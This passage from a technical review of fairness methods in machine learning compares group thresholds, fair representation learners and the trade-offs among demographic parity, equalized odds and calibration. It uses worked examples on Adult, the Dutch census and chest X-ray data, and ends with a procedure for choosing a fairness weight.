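Comparing a learner that doesn't use group membership with a front computed for rules that do may exaggerate the learner's shortfall. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two kinds of record. Records of the first kind have a 0.8 probability of a positive label and make up 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The remaining records have a probability of 0.2. Approving only the first kind gives an error of 20% and a gap of 0.6. A rule that uses both the record and the group can reach parity at an error of 38%, by rejecting some people with the better record in group 1 and approving some with the worse record in group 0. A rule that uses only the record must approve both kinds at the same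 rate to reach parity, which gives an error of 50%. The 12-point difference comes from not using the group, so training can't remove it.

### Group thresholds on an ordinary model

FairBayes, a post-processing method by Zeng and colleagues, is the simplest alternative to fair representation learning and needs no fairness weight in training. As Sakata and Fukuchi describe it, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible threshold shifts to find the smallest shift that keeps the demographic parity gap within a set limit.

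Suppose five men have label probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.30, and five women have 0.80, 0.47, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.20. The gap can be at most 0.2. Because the groups are the same size, a shift of t puts the thresholds at 0.5 + t for men and 0.5 − t for women.

| Shift | Thresholds for men and women | Men approved | Women approved | Men's rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
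| 0.250 | 0.750 and 0.250 | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 0.063 | 0.563 and 0.438 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.031 | 0.531 and 0.469 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.047 | 0.547 and 0.453 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

A shift of 0.125 meets the limit, but the search continues downward because a smaller shift keeps more accuracy. It converges to 0.04, where the man with 0.54 is no longer approved. One man and one woman get different decisions than they would under the ordinary thresholds. Rejecting the man adds 0.08 expected mistakes and approving the woman adds 0.06, so the error rate rises by 1.4 percentage points.

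Each row needs one pass over the scores. On Adult's 30,162 training records, the search takes about 15 passes. When the limit changes, the designer repeats the search without changing the model.

These thresholds lie on the front if the label probabilities are exact, but real models only estimate those probabilities. Kozdoba and colleagues tested a threshold method and FairGBM, which builds boosted decision trees under fairness constraints, on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC (law school admissions). Both methods had considerably lower accuracy than the MIFPO front at the same gap, and neither had a gap above 0.2.

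This shortfall may have arisen because the tested procedure didn't pick the best thresholds, or because the model behind it estimated the probabilities poorly. Using thresholds cannot itself be the cause. MIFPO's curve may also have been too low, because it relied on estimated probabilities while the two methods had to predict recorded labels in a test set.

### One model for many weights

Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, Sakata and Fukuchi's method, keeps FairBayes's search but trains the features so that later thresholding loses less accuracy. Their theory splits accuracy at a given limit into the accuracy at exact parity and the accuracy recovered by loosening the limit. In the earlier example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, parity puts group 1's threshold at 0.6. Approving someone just below that threshold recovers almost 0.2 correct decisions on average, while approving someone at 0.51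 recovers only 0.02.

Slightly loosening the limit therefore helps most when many people are close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. The training penalises the distance between people's features and that boundary. The boundary moves whenever the features change, so the method has to solve two nested optimisation problems. Sakata and Fukuchi adapt an existing gradient algorithm to solve them.

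On real data sets, the method consistently had a better trade-off than FairBayes and was competitive with, sometimes better than, methods that retrain the model for each setting. Transforming the features cannot add information about the label, and FairBayes would already be on the front if its probabilities were exact. The improvement over FairBayes must therefore come from compensating for errors in the estimated scores, and it may shrink with a better base model. The theory also allows for the possibility that features that regain accuracy quickly start from a lower accuracy at parity.

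In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024), Taufiq, Ton and Liu train one network that takes the fairness weight as an additional input. The weight varies during training, so the network learns a family of classifiers, and the user picks one by setting the weight. They also add confidence intervals to the resulting trade-off curve so that auditors don't mistake estimation error for unfairness.

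Sakata and Fukuchi object that such a network must be large. In the earlier work that introduced the technique, a network needed to be about twice as wide to match separate networks each trained for a single weight. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of connections between hidden layers, which adds computation to every later prediction. Still, one large network may require less computation than 30 small ones if the designer needs the whole curve.

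Gupta and colleagues shortened an ordinary sweep by training FCRL for 200 passes through the data at one value of the weight β, then changing β in small steps and training for 20 more passes at each. Thirty points took 780 passes instead of 6,000, and the curve was about as good as with separate training. This reduces the computation needed for a sweep with representation learners, though FairBayes still needs far less.

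### Thresholds against representations

André Cruz and Moritz Hardt provide the broadest evidence for thresholds in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They evaluated thousands of models on several tabular data sets, using equal error rates across groups as the fairness goal. Post-processing an accurate model gave a trade-off curve that matched or beat those of every other method they were able to test.

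Cruz and Hardt trace many earlier claims that new methods beat post-processing to two flaws in the comparisons. Some studies gave the new method a better underlying model than the post-processing baseline, and some compared a method that allowed a small disparity with post-processing that allowed none. To correct for both, Cruz and Hardt first "unprocess" each fair model, undoing its fairness adjustment by choosing the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy. This shows how good the underlying model is. They can then apply post-processing to the best model, with the same disparity as the method it is compared with.

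Their result concerns error rates, but the theoretical case for thresholds is even stronger for demographic parity. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 proof by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing can fall short of the best accuracy under equalized odds. Under demographic parity, post-processing can reach the best accuracy if the probabilities are exact and the classifier may use the group. For a single, known decision under these conditions, an adversary or a kernel penalty has no advantage that could justify a sweep of full training runs.

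Thresholds require each person's group when the decision is made. A lender may not have collected this information, or the law may forbid using it. An encoder that works from the record alone avoids this problem but can lose a lot of accuracy, such as the 12 points lost in the example with two kinds of record. Some fair representations still require the group, because the encoders of the prototype method and normalizing flows need it for each new applicant.

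The stronger case for representations is that people whom the impartial party cannot supervise can reuse them. Group thresholds correct one decision, and a bank that receives the underlying scores can ignore the thresholds. A credit bureau would have to set new thresholds for every product of every bank and check that the banks apply them, but it would have to build a representation that hides the group well only once. Such a bureau needs to know how much accuracy the representation allows on tasks nobody has specified yet, which neither the area score nor any of the estimated fronts measures.

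## What the error rate and the parity gap leave out

Each point on a trade-off curve gives a model's error rate and the difference in its approval rates between groups. It leaves out how the errors are divided between the groups and whether a score means the same thing in each. The errors can become more unevenly divided, and the scores less comparable, while the parity gap shrinks.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measures these side effects on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular data were Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, crime figures for US communities and credit card records from Taiwan. The 1,800 tabular runs used Fair Normalizing Flows, which trains a separate encoder for each group, with seven fairness weights γ from 0 to 1.

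They also varied the base rates by using four versions of each tabular data set: the natural one, one with equal base rates, and two that left out half or three quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census, the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the sensitive attribute is sex. The natural base rates are 33% for women and 63% for men. Leaving out half of the women with high-level occupations lowers the women's rate to 20%, and the main results come from this version.

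| Dutch census | Ordinary model | Fair model, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| AUROC for the label | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AUROC for guessing sex from the representation | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 64% |

AUROC is the AUC used earlier, here the chance that a random person with a positive label gets a higher score than a random person with a negative one. The equalized-odds gap measures how much the groups differ in their true and false positive rates. A plot of error against the parity gap would show that the fair model makes twice as many mistakes and has almost no parity gap, but not that its equalized-odds gap is six times as large as before.

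At the natural base rates, the fair model had a parity gap of 0.01 but still had an equalized-odds gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the altered base rates did not cause the equalized-odds gap or the loss of AUROC. Parity alone does not explain the whole loss of AUROC either. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores of the two groups and left the representation unchanged, the parity gap was also about 0.01 and the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26, but the AUROC was 0.81.

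### Why equal approval rates give unequal error rates

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) explains the conflict with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 applicants with long careers, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 younger applicants.

| Goal | Applicants | Preselected among those who would repay | Preselected among those who would not | Preselected in total |
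|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Older | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 2,600 (43%) |
| Equalized odds | Younger | 140 of 200 (70%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 680 (34%) |
| Parity | Older | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 1,800 (30%) |
| Parity | Younger | 140 of 200 (70%) | 460 of 1,800 (26%) | 600 (30%) |

If the bank accepts good applicants at the same rate in both age groups, and does the same for bad applicants, it preselects a larger share of the older group, because more of that group are good applicants. To preselect 30% of each group without turning away more good applicants, the bank has to accept young bad applicants more often than older ones. Choosing 30% of everyone at random would equalize the rates for good applicants, for bad applicants and for each group overall, but the bank would learn nothing about who will repay.

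*The Pokémon Theorem* has a general identity that covers both cases. For a yes-or-no decision, with base rates p₀ and p₁, it becomes

difference in approval rates = p₀ × (difference in true positive rates) + (1 − p₀) × (difference in false positive rates) + (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

where each difference is group 0 minus group 1, and TPR₁ and FPR₁ are the true and false positive rates of group 1. With the older applicants as group 0, the parity rows give 0.333 × 0 + 0.667 × (−0.156) + 0.233 × 0.444 = 0. The last term is positive whenever the base rate is higher in group 0 and the decision is better than random in group 1. Unequal error rates must then cancel it if the approval rates are to match.

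### Scores that mean different things

Parity also conflicts with calibration by group, which requires scores to match the true chances of a positive label among men and among women separately. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, their average scores are equal. When their base rates differ, at least one group's average score must differ from its base rate, so that group's scores are not calibrated.

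In the fair Dutch model, women's scores were on average 22.4 percentage points too high and men's were 21.9 points too low. These errors add up to 44 points, about the difference in base rates (42 points in the training data). This must happen on any data set, because if average scores are equal, the whole difference in base rates remains as error. The results on the other data sets agree fairly well.

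| Data set | Difference in base rates (training data) | Difference in average score error, ordinary model | Difference in average score error, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Dutch census | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| US communities | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

A positive decision can also become less informative for one group relative to the other. In the mortgage example, under equalized odds, 54% of the older applicants the bank preselects would repay, compared with 21% of the younger ones. Under parity, the figures are 78% and 23%. A loan officer who noticed this would have reason to trust the preselection less for younger applicants, and might bring back the difference that parity had removed. On the Dutch census, the gap between the groups in the share of positive decisions that were correct rose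 from 0.27 to 0.63.

### Where the equalized-odds gap falls

The chest X-ray results look quite different. The tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the sensitive attribute. Parikh and colleagues left out half of the positive images of women.

| Fairness weight γ | Edema: parity gap | Edema: equalized-odds gap | Cardiomegaly: parity gap | Cardiomegaly: equalized-odds gap |
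|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

The equalized-odds gap was smallest at the middle weight. At the highest weight it was still about half that of the ordinary model, and AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on both tasks. But calibration got steadily worse. For edema, the difference in average score error rose from 0.013 to 0.101.

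The identity suggests why. Under equalized odds, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The base rates for edema in the test set are 30.9% for men and 20.5% for women, and an AUROC of 0.84 usually goes with a difference of about 0.5 between the true and false positive rates. Equalized odds should therefore hold at a parity gap of about 0.05. The ordinary model's gap was well above that, so a moderate weight improved both parity and equalized odds, while a high weight reduced the gap past the best point for equalized odds. For the Dutch census, the same calculation gives about 0.27. The ordinary model's gap was already 0.30, so nearly all of the reduction toward parity moved the model away from equalized odds.

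The Adult dataset does not fit this explanation. Its ordinary model had a parity gap of 0.40, far above the level where equalized odds should hold, but the fair model's equalized-odds gap was larger than the ordinary model's at every weight.

The results also depend on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data, and also reported results at the usual threshold of 0.5.

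| Data set | Chosen threshold: ordinary | Chosen threshold: γ = 1 | Threshold 0.5: ordinary | Threshold 0.5: γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| US communities | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the fair model had a larger equalized-odds gap than the ordinary model only on the Dutch census. The paper's text also has this result for the US communities, but the figures are 0.19 for the fair model and 0.27 for the ordinary one. Some of the small gaps mean little. The fair Adult model was right for 78% of people at this threshold, about as many as a model that always answers "no". It approved so few people that both groups' true and false positive rates must have been low, and therefore close together.

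Raising the fairness weight can narrow the equalized-odds gap rather than widen it if the ordinary model exaggerates the difference in base rates.

### Aligning people who have the same label

An encoder can instead match the two groups' distributions of representations separately for positive and negative labels. Any classifier on such a representation satisfies equalized odds, because a woman who earns over $50,000 is as likely as a man who does to fall into any region of the representation. The groups' overall distributions can still differ if one group has a larger share of high earners.

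Zhao and colleagues built a learner called CFAIR on this idea. It has two adversaries, one that guesses the group among people with negative labels and one that does so among people with positive labels. The encoder and label predictor minimise

BER of the label predictor − λ × (BER of the first adversary + BER of the second adversary)

and the adversaries maximise the same quantity. BER is the balanced error rate. For the label predictor it is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, and for an adversary it is the share of men it gets wrong plus the share of women it gets wrong. Since these rates change in jumps, training uses log-loss instead and gives each class a weight that makes up for its size.

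Perfect alignment within labels also limits the parity gap. Under equalized odds, the gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. Zhao and colleagues prove this by bounding the difference in approvals and the difference in rejections separately, then averaging the two bounds. The limit is 0.197 on Adult and 0.129 on COMPAS. It is easy to meet on Adult, where an ordinary network had a gap of 0.189 without any penalty.

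The balanced loss for the label is separately meant to bring the two groups' error rates closer together. Under equalized odds, these error rates differ by the difference in base rates times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a classifier on Adult has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%. Men's error rate is then about 7 percentage points higher than women's, because a larger share of men have positive labels. If the false positive and false negative rates are both 18%, each group has an error rate of 18%. But the overall error rate rises from 13.6% to 18%, because three quarters of the people in Adult have negative labels and the classifier now makes more mistakes about them.

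In the sweeps on Adult, with weights from 0.1 to 1,000, CFAIR reduced the difference in error rates from about 0.12 to almost zero, which none of the other learners did, but it also raised the joint error. A variant with the ordinary log-loss for the label kept the small equalized-odds gap but left the difference in error rates at about 0.12. Both versions also narrowed the parity gap, though an adversary that did not use the labels narrowed it more.

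On COMPAS, where 46.7% of the labels are positive, the balanced loss is close to the ordinary loss. Every learner lost accuracy as the weight rose from 0.1 to 10, and CFAIR lost the least while reducing all three gaps. Whether CFAIR is a good choice therefore depends a lot on how common positive labels are.

### The 2026 results for alignment within labels

Parikh and colleagues tested the same idea with normalizing flows. In their main results, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of the ordinary model's on all five tabular data sets, and the equalized-odds gap fell on four of them. But their appendix lists separate figures for the three training runs of what should be the same experiment, and those figures are much worse.

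| Data set | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary model | Aligned within labels, main results | Aligned within labels, average of the separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| US communities | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The paper does not explain the disagreement. Its threshold comparison matches the main results, so the separate runs may have used different settings. Even so, the tabular evidence is weaker than the main results suggest. The X-ray evidence does not have this problem. At γ = 0.95, alignment within labels reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.102 to 0.016 for edema and from 0.092 to 0.014 for cardiomegaly, with almost no change in AUROC.

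Alignment within labels conflicts with calibration by group. For edema, the difference in average score error rose from 0.013 to 0.072. Alignment can also hide real differences between people with the same label, such as disease severity, as Parikh and colleagues point out.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and 50 of the men but only 20 of the women have a severe form. An ordinary representation has two values, "mild" and "severe". To align the groups among ill people, the encoder has to give the value "severe" to equal shares of men and women. If it leaves the men's values unchanged, it must also give "severe" to 30 women with mild disease. The value "severe" would then be correct for every man who receives it but for only 40% of the women who do. A doctor who used it to decide on surgery would operate on 30 women who do not need it. The error rates for detecting the disease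 would still be equal, since all 200 people have the same label.

### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. The second case is called levelling down. Suppose a screening test finds 70% of ill men and 50% of ill women. Lowering the men's rate to 50% closes the gap, but the test then misses 200 more of every 1,000 ill men, and no woman benefits.

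In Zhao and Gordon's sweep on Adult, both groups' error rates rose as the weight increased up to 5, but the women's rate, which was lower, rose more. If the slight narrowing of the difference between the two rates is more than noise, it came entirely from making predictions worse for women.

CFAIR also raised women's error rate when it equalized error rates on Adult. The ordinary network's error rate was about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. If that difference disappears without the sum of the two rates falling, women's error rate must rise by at least 6 points. Men's error rate may have fallen at the same time, so this need not be pure levelling down.

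*The Pokémon Theorem* reports a clearer example involving equalized odds. Its experiments used ten random splits each of Adult, COMPAS and newer income data from California. The goal was to find the most informative decision with equal error rates across groups, using randomised thresholds for each group and measuring information by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 cases, this decision was exactly as informative as the best threshold rule for the harder-to-predict group, so that group neither gained nor lost, while the other group lost its whole advantage.

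Reporting each group's error rates next to the gaps would reveal levelling down, where a gap shrinks because predictions get worse for the group that is easier to predict. Better features for the harder group could instead close the gap by improving that group's predictions, but changing the fairness weight cannot add those features.

### When base rates change after deployment

Parity can disappear when a model is applied to a new population, as in the example of the bank branch next to a hospital, even if only the base rates differ. Suppose that 40% of each group have positive labels, and a classifier approves 70% of the people with positive labels and 20% of the others. It approves 40% of each group. If one group's base rate later drops to 20% and the classifier's true and false positive rates stay at 70% and 20%, it approves 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% of that group, which creates a parity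 gap of 0.10.

Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates, then tested them after removing three quarters of one group's positive examples from the test data. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for the encoder that aligned the groups as a whole. For the encoder that aligned them within labels, the equalized-odds gap stayed low (0.05 before the shift, 0.03 after), but the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Someone who cares about parity would still prefer the first encoder after the shift, even though its guarantee no longer holds.

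The stability of equalized odds depends on the assumption that people with the same label have the same kinds of records as before. Deleting examples at random satisfies this assumption by construction, but real changes may not. One of the paper's examples is new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. Such criteria would also change who counts as ill, and so probably what the records of ill people look like.

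*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses a causal model of biased data to prove that, if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that ordinary training would have encoded harms performance. Removing it can therefore improve predictions only if the population changes, and such a change can also break parity.

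### Group information that remains

A representation can have a small parity gap and still reveal the group. In the X-ray experiments, Parikh and colleagues also tried an adversary with gradient reversal. It cut the parity gap for edema from 0.147 to 0.069, but new classifiers could still predict a patient's sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.95. The information remained when they tried eight adversary strengths with five random seeds each. Some of the other methods stopped linear classifiers from predicting the group but did not stop nonlinear ones.

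They suggest that this failure may explain why earlier studies found that such training helps. A penalty that removes only part of the group information can stop a model from relying on it too much, while the part that remains helps predict the label. If so, a method that removed all the group information would do worse than those studies imply.

The problem also occurs outside X-rays. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) reports that new classifiers identified the group with 100% accuracy from the representations of LAFTR and FCRL, even at strong fairness weights. FCRL had the highest area score in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, so a representation can give one classifier a good trade-off curve and still reveal everyone's group.

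In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, fitting 225,000 models and another 110,000 with software that automatically searches for the best classifier. They used this search to recover the sensitive attribute from representations that were supposed to be fair. They conclude that it is very hard to remove the attribute with an encoder that is deterministic (the same record always gives the same output) and does not round its output to a limited set of values. Such an encoder can leave information about group membership in tiny differences between output values that an adversary never learns to detect during training.

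Whether the remaining information matters depends on who uses the representation. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, studied film recommendations for about 6,000 users, with gender and age as sensitive attributes. As they strengthened the fairness training, the lists of 40 recommended films became almost useless for guessing a user's group, but a classifier could still guess it from the representation with an AUROC of about 0.6. They argue that removing more information at that point would probably make the recommendations worse without making them more equal.

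The two classifiers may have missed some differences between the lists, since one sometimes failed to find patterns that the other found. But the main point holds for any single decision. A company that only makes its own recommendations can measure those and ignore what is left in the representation, while a credit bureau that sends representations to banks cannot.

### The case for parity when labels are biased

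Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer aligning whole groups to aligning groups within each label. Defenders of demographic parity can reply that equalized odds depends on the labels, and that equal error rates are the wrong goal if those labels record past discrimination.

In the earlier example of biased records, half of the 40 qualified people in group B are labeled unqualified, while all the qualified people in group A are labeled correctly. A classifier that copies these labels satisfies equalized odds. One that approves all the qualified people and no one else satisfies demographic parity but fails equalized odds, because it approves 20 of the 80 people in B labeled unqualified (25%) and none of the 60 in A.

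Bargh and colleagues advise caution with any fairness measure that relies on labels such as past hiring decisions, which are less objective than a record of whether someone repaid a mortgage. Vassøy and colleagues similarly point out that, in career recommendation, men and women may now want more similar jobs than older data indicate. Demographic parity can also be measured when nobody knows the true labels, because it needs only the decisions and the groups. Bargh and colleagues note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check of this kind for algorithms that select people for investigation.

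This reply weakens the most striking result in the 2026 study. The label in the Dutch census is a high-level occupation, and discrimination may have kept some women out of such jobs. If so, the rise in the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 partly measures how far the fair model departs from that history, and a defender of parity wants that departure. The reply does not help if the aim is to predict who currently holds such a job. For a disease that is more common in men, it applies only if there is reason to think doctors have overlooked the disease in women.

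## Choosing a working weight

After a sweep, the designer still has to choose one of the models. Unequal error rates, other side effects, and doubts about the labels can rule some out, but usually more than one remains. Any rule for choosing among the rest puts a value on fairness relative to accuracy, even if it looks purely technical.

### Selection rules on the five Adult models

Zhao and Gordon's sweep is small enough to try several rules by hand.

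| Rule | Weight selected | Value judgement in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error rate | No penalty | The gap doesn't matter |
| Smallest gap | 50 | Any reduction in the gap justifies any number of mistakes |
| Largest accuracy minus gap | 5 | A point of gap is as bad as a point of error |
| Lowest error with a gap of at most 0.05 | 5 | Gaps up to 0.05 are acceptable, and larger ones never are |
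| Smallest gap with an error rate of at most 0.165 | 1 | More than 16.5% error is unacceptable, however fair the model |
| Lowest error rate in the group with more mistakes | No penalty | Only the worse-predicted group counts |

The weight with the smallest demographic parity gap is hard to justify over weight 5, because its error rate is 3.5 percentage points higher and its gap is only 0.004 smaller, which is within the noise.

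Accuracy minus the demographic parity gap is 0.654 without a penalty, 0.651 at weight 0.1, 0.725 at weight 1, 0.802 at weight 5 and 0.771 at weight 50. Choosing the weight with the highest value treats a point of accuracy and a point of the gap as equally important. A designer who follows this rule would accept about 151 more mistakes among the 15,060 people in the Adult test set to close the gap by one percentage point. That is far more than necessary if the classifier may use the group, because approving 49 more of the roughly 4,900 women would also close the gap by a point and would add at most 49 mistakes, or about a third of a point of error. With such a classifier, a designer following the rule would always go all the way to parity.

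The limit on error gives the least stable choice. Raising it from 0.165 to 0.166, which allows about 15 more misclassified people, changes the selected weight from 1 to 5 and the gap from 0.113 to 0.032. The standard error of the error rate is about 0.003, so a different test set could easily reverse the choice. The limit on the gap gives a much more stable choice here, because any limit from 0.032 to just below 0.113 selects weight 5. A limit of 0.03 selects weight 50, and none of the five models meets a limit of 0.02.

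A designer can also state a price c openly and choose the finished model with the lowest error + c × gap.

| Price, in points of error per point of gap | Extra mistakes accepted per point of gap | Weight selected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.057 | Fewer than about 9 | No penalty |
| 0.057 to 8.75 | About 9 to 1,300 | 5 |
| Above 8.75 | More than about 1,300 | 50 |

No weighted sum of error and parity gap selects weight 1. It beats the unpenalised network only if we accept more than 0.066 of added error per unit reduction in the gap, and it beats weight 5 only if we accept less than 0.049. The limit on error does select it.

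The designer uses c to weight the demographic parity gap measured after training, while the fairness weight λ multiplies the adversary's log-loss during training, so the two can have different values. For example, a designer with c = 0.1 would choose the network that Zhao and Gordon trained with λ = 5.

Two people with very different values could both choose weight 5, even if one would accept ten extra mistakes to reduce the gap by a point and the other would accept a thousand. They agree partly because the grid is coarse. It has no models between weights 5 and 50, so we don't know whether a moderate increase in error could make the gap somewhat smaller. If a network at weight 10 had a gap of 0.020 and an error rate of 17.2%, it would be a better choice than weight 5 for anyone willing to accept more than 0.5 points of error per point of gap removed.

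### How Zemel and colleagues chose their settings

Zemel and colleagues tried 30 settings of their prototype method. They fixed the reconstruction weight A_x at 0.01, chose the prediction weight A_y from 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and chose the fairness weight A_z from the same values plus 0. The ratio A_z/A_y, which corresponds to λ, was therefore either 0 or between 0.01 and 100, with each nonzero value 2 or 2.5 times the one before.

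They selected one setting for the smallest discrimination on validation data and another for the largest difference between accuracy and discrimination. Their accuracy and discrimination measures both use the scores without a threshold. Someone with a positive label and a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 correct, so "accuracy" here is the average probability the model gives to the recorded label. The two criteria are similar to the rules in the table above, but they could select different models.

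The paper shows the results as bar charts without printed values. On German credit records, Adult and the records of 147,473 patients, the prototype method reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy under both criteria. A fair version of naive Bayes, which changes some training labels until both groups have the same share of positive labels, did well on Adult but much worse on the patient records. Logistic regression with a fairness penalty was more consistent but did not match the prototype method overall.

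On the Adult dataset, the penalty made the average prototype assignments for men and women nearly equal. In the model with the highest value of accuracy minus discrimination, no prototype's average assignment differed between the two groups by more than 0.0027. If that model had ten prototypes, the score gap could be at most 0.0135.

Zemel and colleagues tried 30 settings of their own method, but only five penalty strengths for logistic regression and four variants of naive Bayes. They measured the final results on separate test data, so trying 30 settings does not directly inflate those results, but it did give them more chances to find a good setting for their own method.

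### A tuning procedure

A sweep can support a choice without deciding it in advance if the team works in this order:

1. Write down the gap to measure, the decision threshold, the groups, the limit and the selection rule before training anything. Decide also what to do if no model meets the limit.
2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and leave the test set alone.
3. Train one model with no penalty and others at weights that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.
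4. Add weights where the curve bends.
5. Repeat each weight with at least five random seeds, and average the error and the gap for each weight.
6. Apply the selection rule to the validation results, using the upper end of the gap's confidence interval instead of the measured gap.
7. Evaluate the chosen model once on the test set, and report its error rate and gap with intervals.
8. Report each group's wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and the number of models trained.

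Spacing the weights by a constant factor matters because useful weights can differ by several orders of magnitude. A grid from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 would have skipped the whole range in which the gap on Adult fell from 0.189 to 0.032. After Zhao and Gordon's first sweep, a team following this procedure would add weights of about 1.7 and 2.9 between 1 and 5, where the gap drops, and about 9, 16 and 28 between 5 and 50, where the error rises.

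Islam and colleagues got better results when they tuned network size and learning rate as well as the weight. A team that does this should give the unpenalised model the same number of tuning attempts. Otherwise, part of the penalty's apparent effect will come from the extra tuning.

The team can estimate the intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the men and women in the test set separately, with replacement, and recomputes the error and the gap. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values for each measure give its interval. These intervals account for variation in who is in the test set, but not for variation between training runs, which the team can measure only by training the network repeatedly.

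At weight 5, the measured gap is 0.032 with a standard error of about 0.007, which gives an interval of roughly 0.018 to 0.046. The whole interval is below 0.05, so the model would meet that limit even under the stricter test in step 6. Zhao and Gordon did only one run per weight, so their results don't show whether a second network trained at weight 5 would also meet the limit.

Group error rates can still change the choice of weight. Between no penalty and weight 5, women's error rate rises by about 18% of its starting value and men's by only 3%. Whether this leaves women worse off depends on the kind of error, since a wrongful rejection hurts a woman but a wrongful approval may help her. The choice therefore requires separate rates of wrongful approval and wrongful rejection for each group.

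### Why the best run looks better than it is

Suppose a team trains 30 models that all have a true gap of 0.06, and the limit is 0.05. With a validation set of 6,000 people like those in Adult, the standard error of each measured gap is about 0.01, so each model has a 16% chance of measuring below the limit by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is over 99% with 30 models and 58% with five. The smallest of the 30 measured gaps would average about 0.04, but the chosen model's gap on new people would still be 0.06.

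In a real sweep the chance is lower, because the team tests every model on the same people, which partly correlates the models' errors. Some differences between runs are also real. One random seed can produce a fairer network than another, and a team that deploys that network keeps the benefit. But the best model in a search usually scores well partly by luck, and that part of its advantage disappears on new data. A test set not used in the search therefore gives an unbiased estimate, as long as nobody chooses another model after seeing the results.

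The problem is severe on small data sets. In the benchmark by Han, Chi and colleagues, unpenalised networks on the German credit data had an average gap between age groups of 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, the smallest gap in ten runs would average about 3 points, and the smallest in 30 would average near zero. A paper that reported only the best run could therefore show near parity without using a fairness method.

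A developer can do the same with the selection rule. After seeing Zhao and Gordon's five results, a company that cares mostly about accuracy could announce an error limit of 0.165 and deploy the network with a gap of 0.113. It could also report the gap in average scores, move the decision threshold, or try several ways of splitting the data. Each choice has a reasonable justification, so the practice is hard to detect from the final numbers.

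Writing the rule down first removes most of this freedom, if someone outside the team can see when it was written. Publishing every run removes more of it, and an auditor can check what remains using data the company has never seen. Stating a limit on the gap also helps because, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, others can see when the limit changes.

### Why a weight does not carry over

On the Adult dataset, Zhao and Gordon's adversary left a demographic parity gap of 3.2 points at a weight of 5. Liu and colleagues' Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left a similar gap, 2.8 points, at a weight of 0.05. A designer who reused the adversary's weight of 5 for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty would be using a hundred times the weight that produced the 2.8-point gap.

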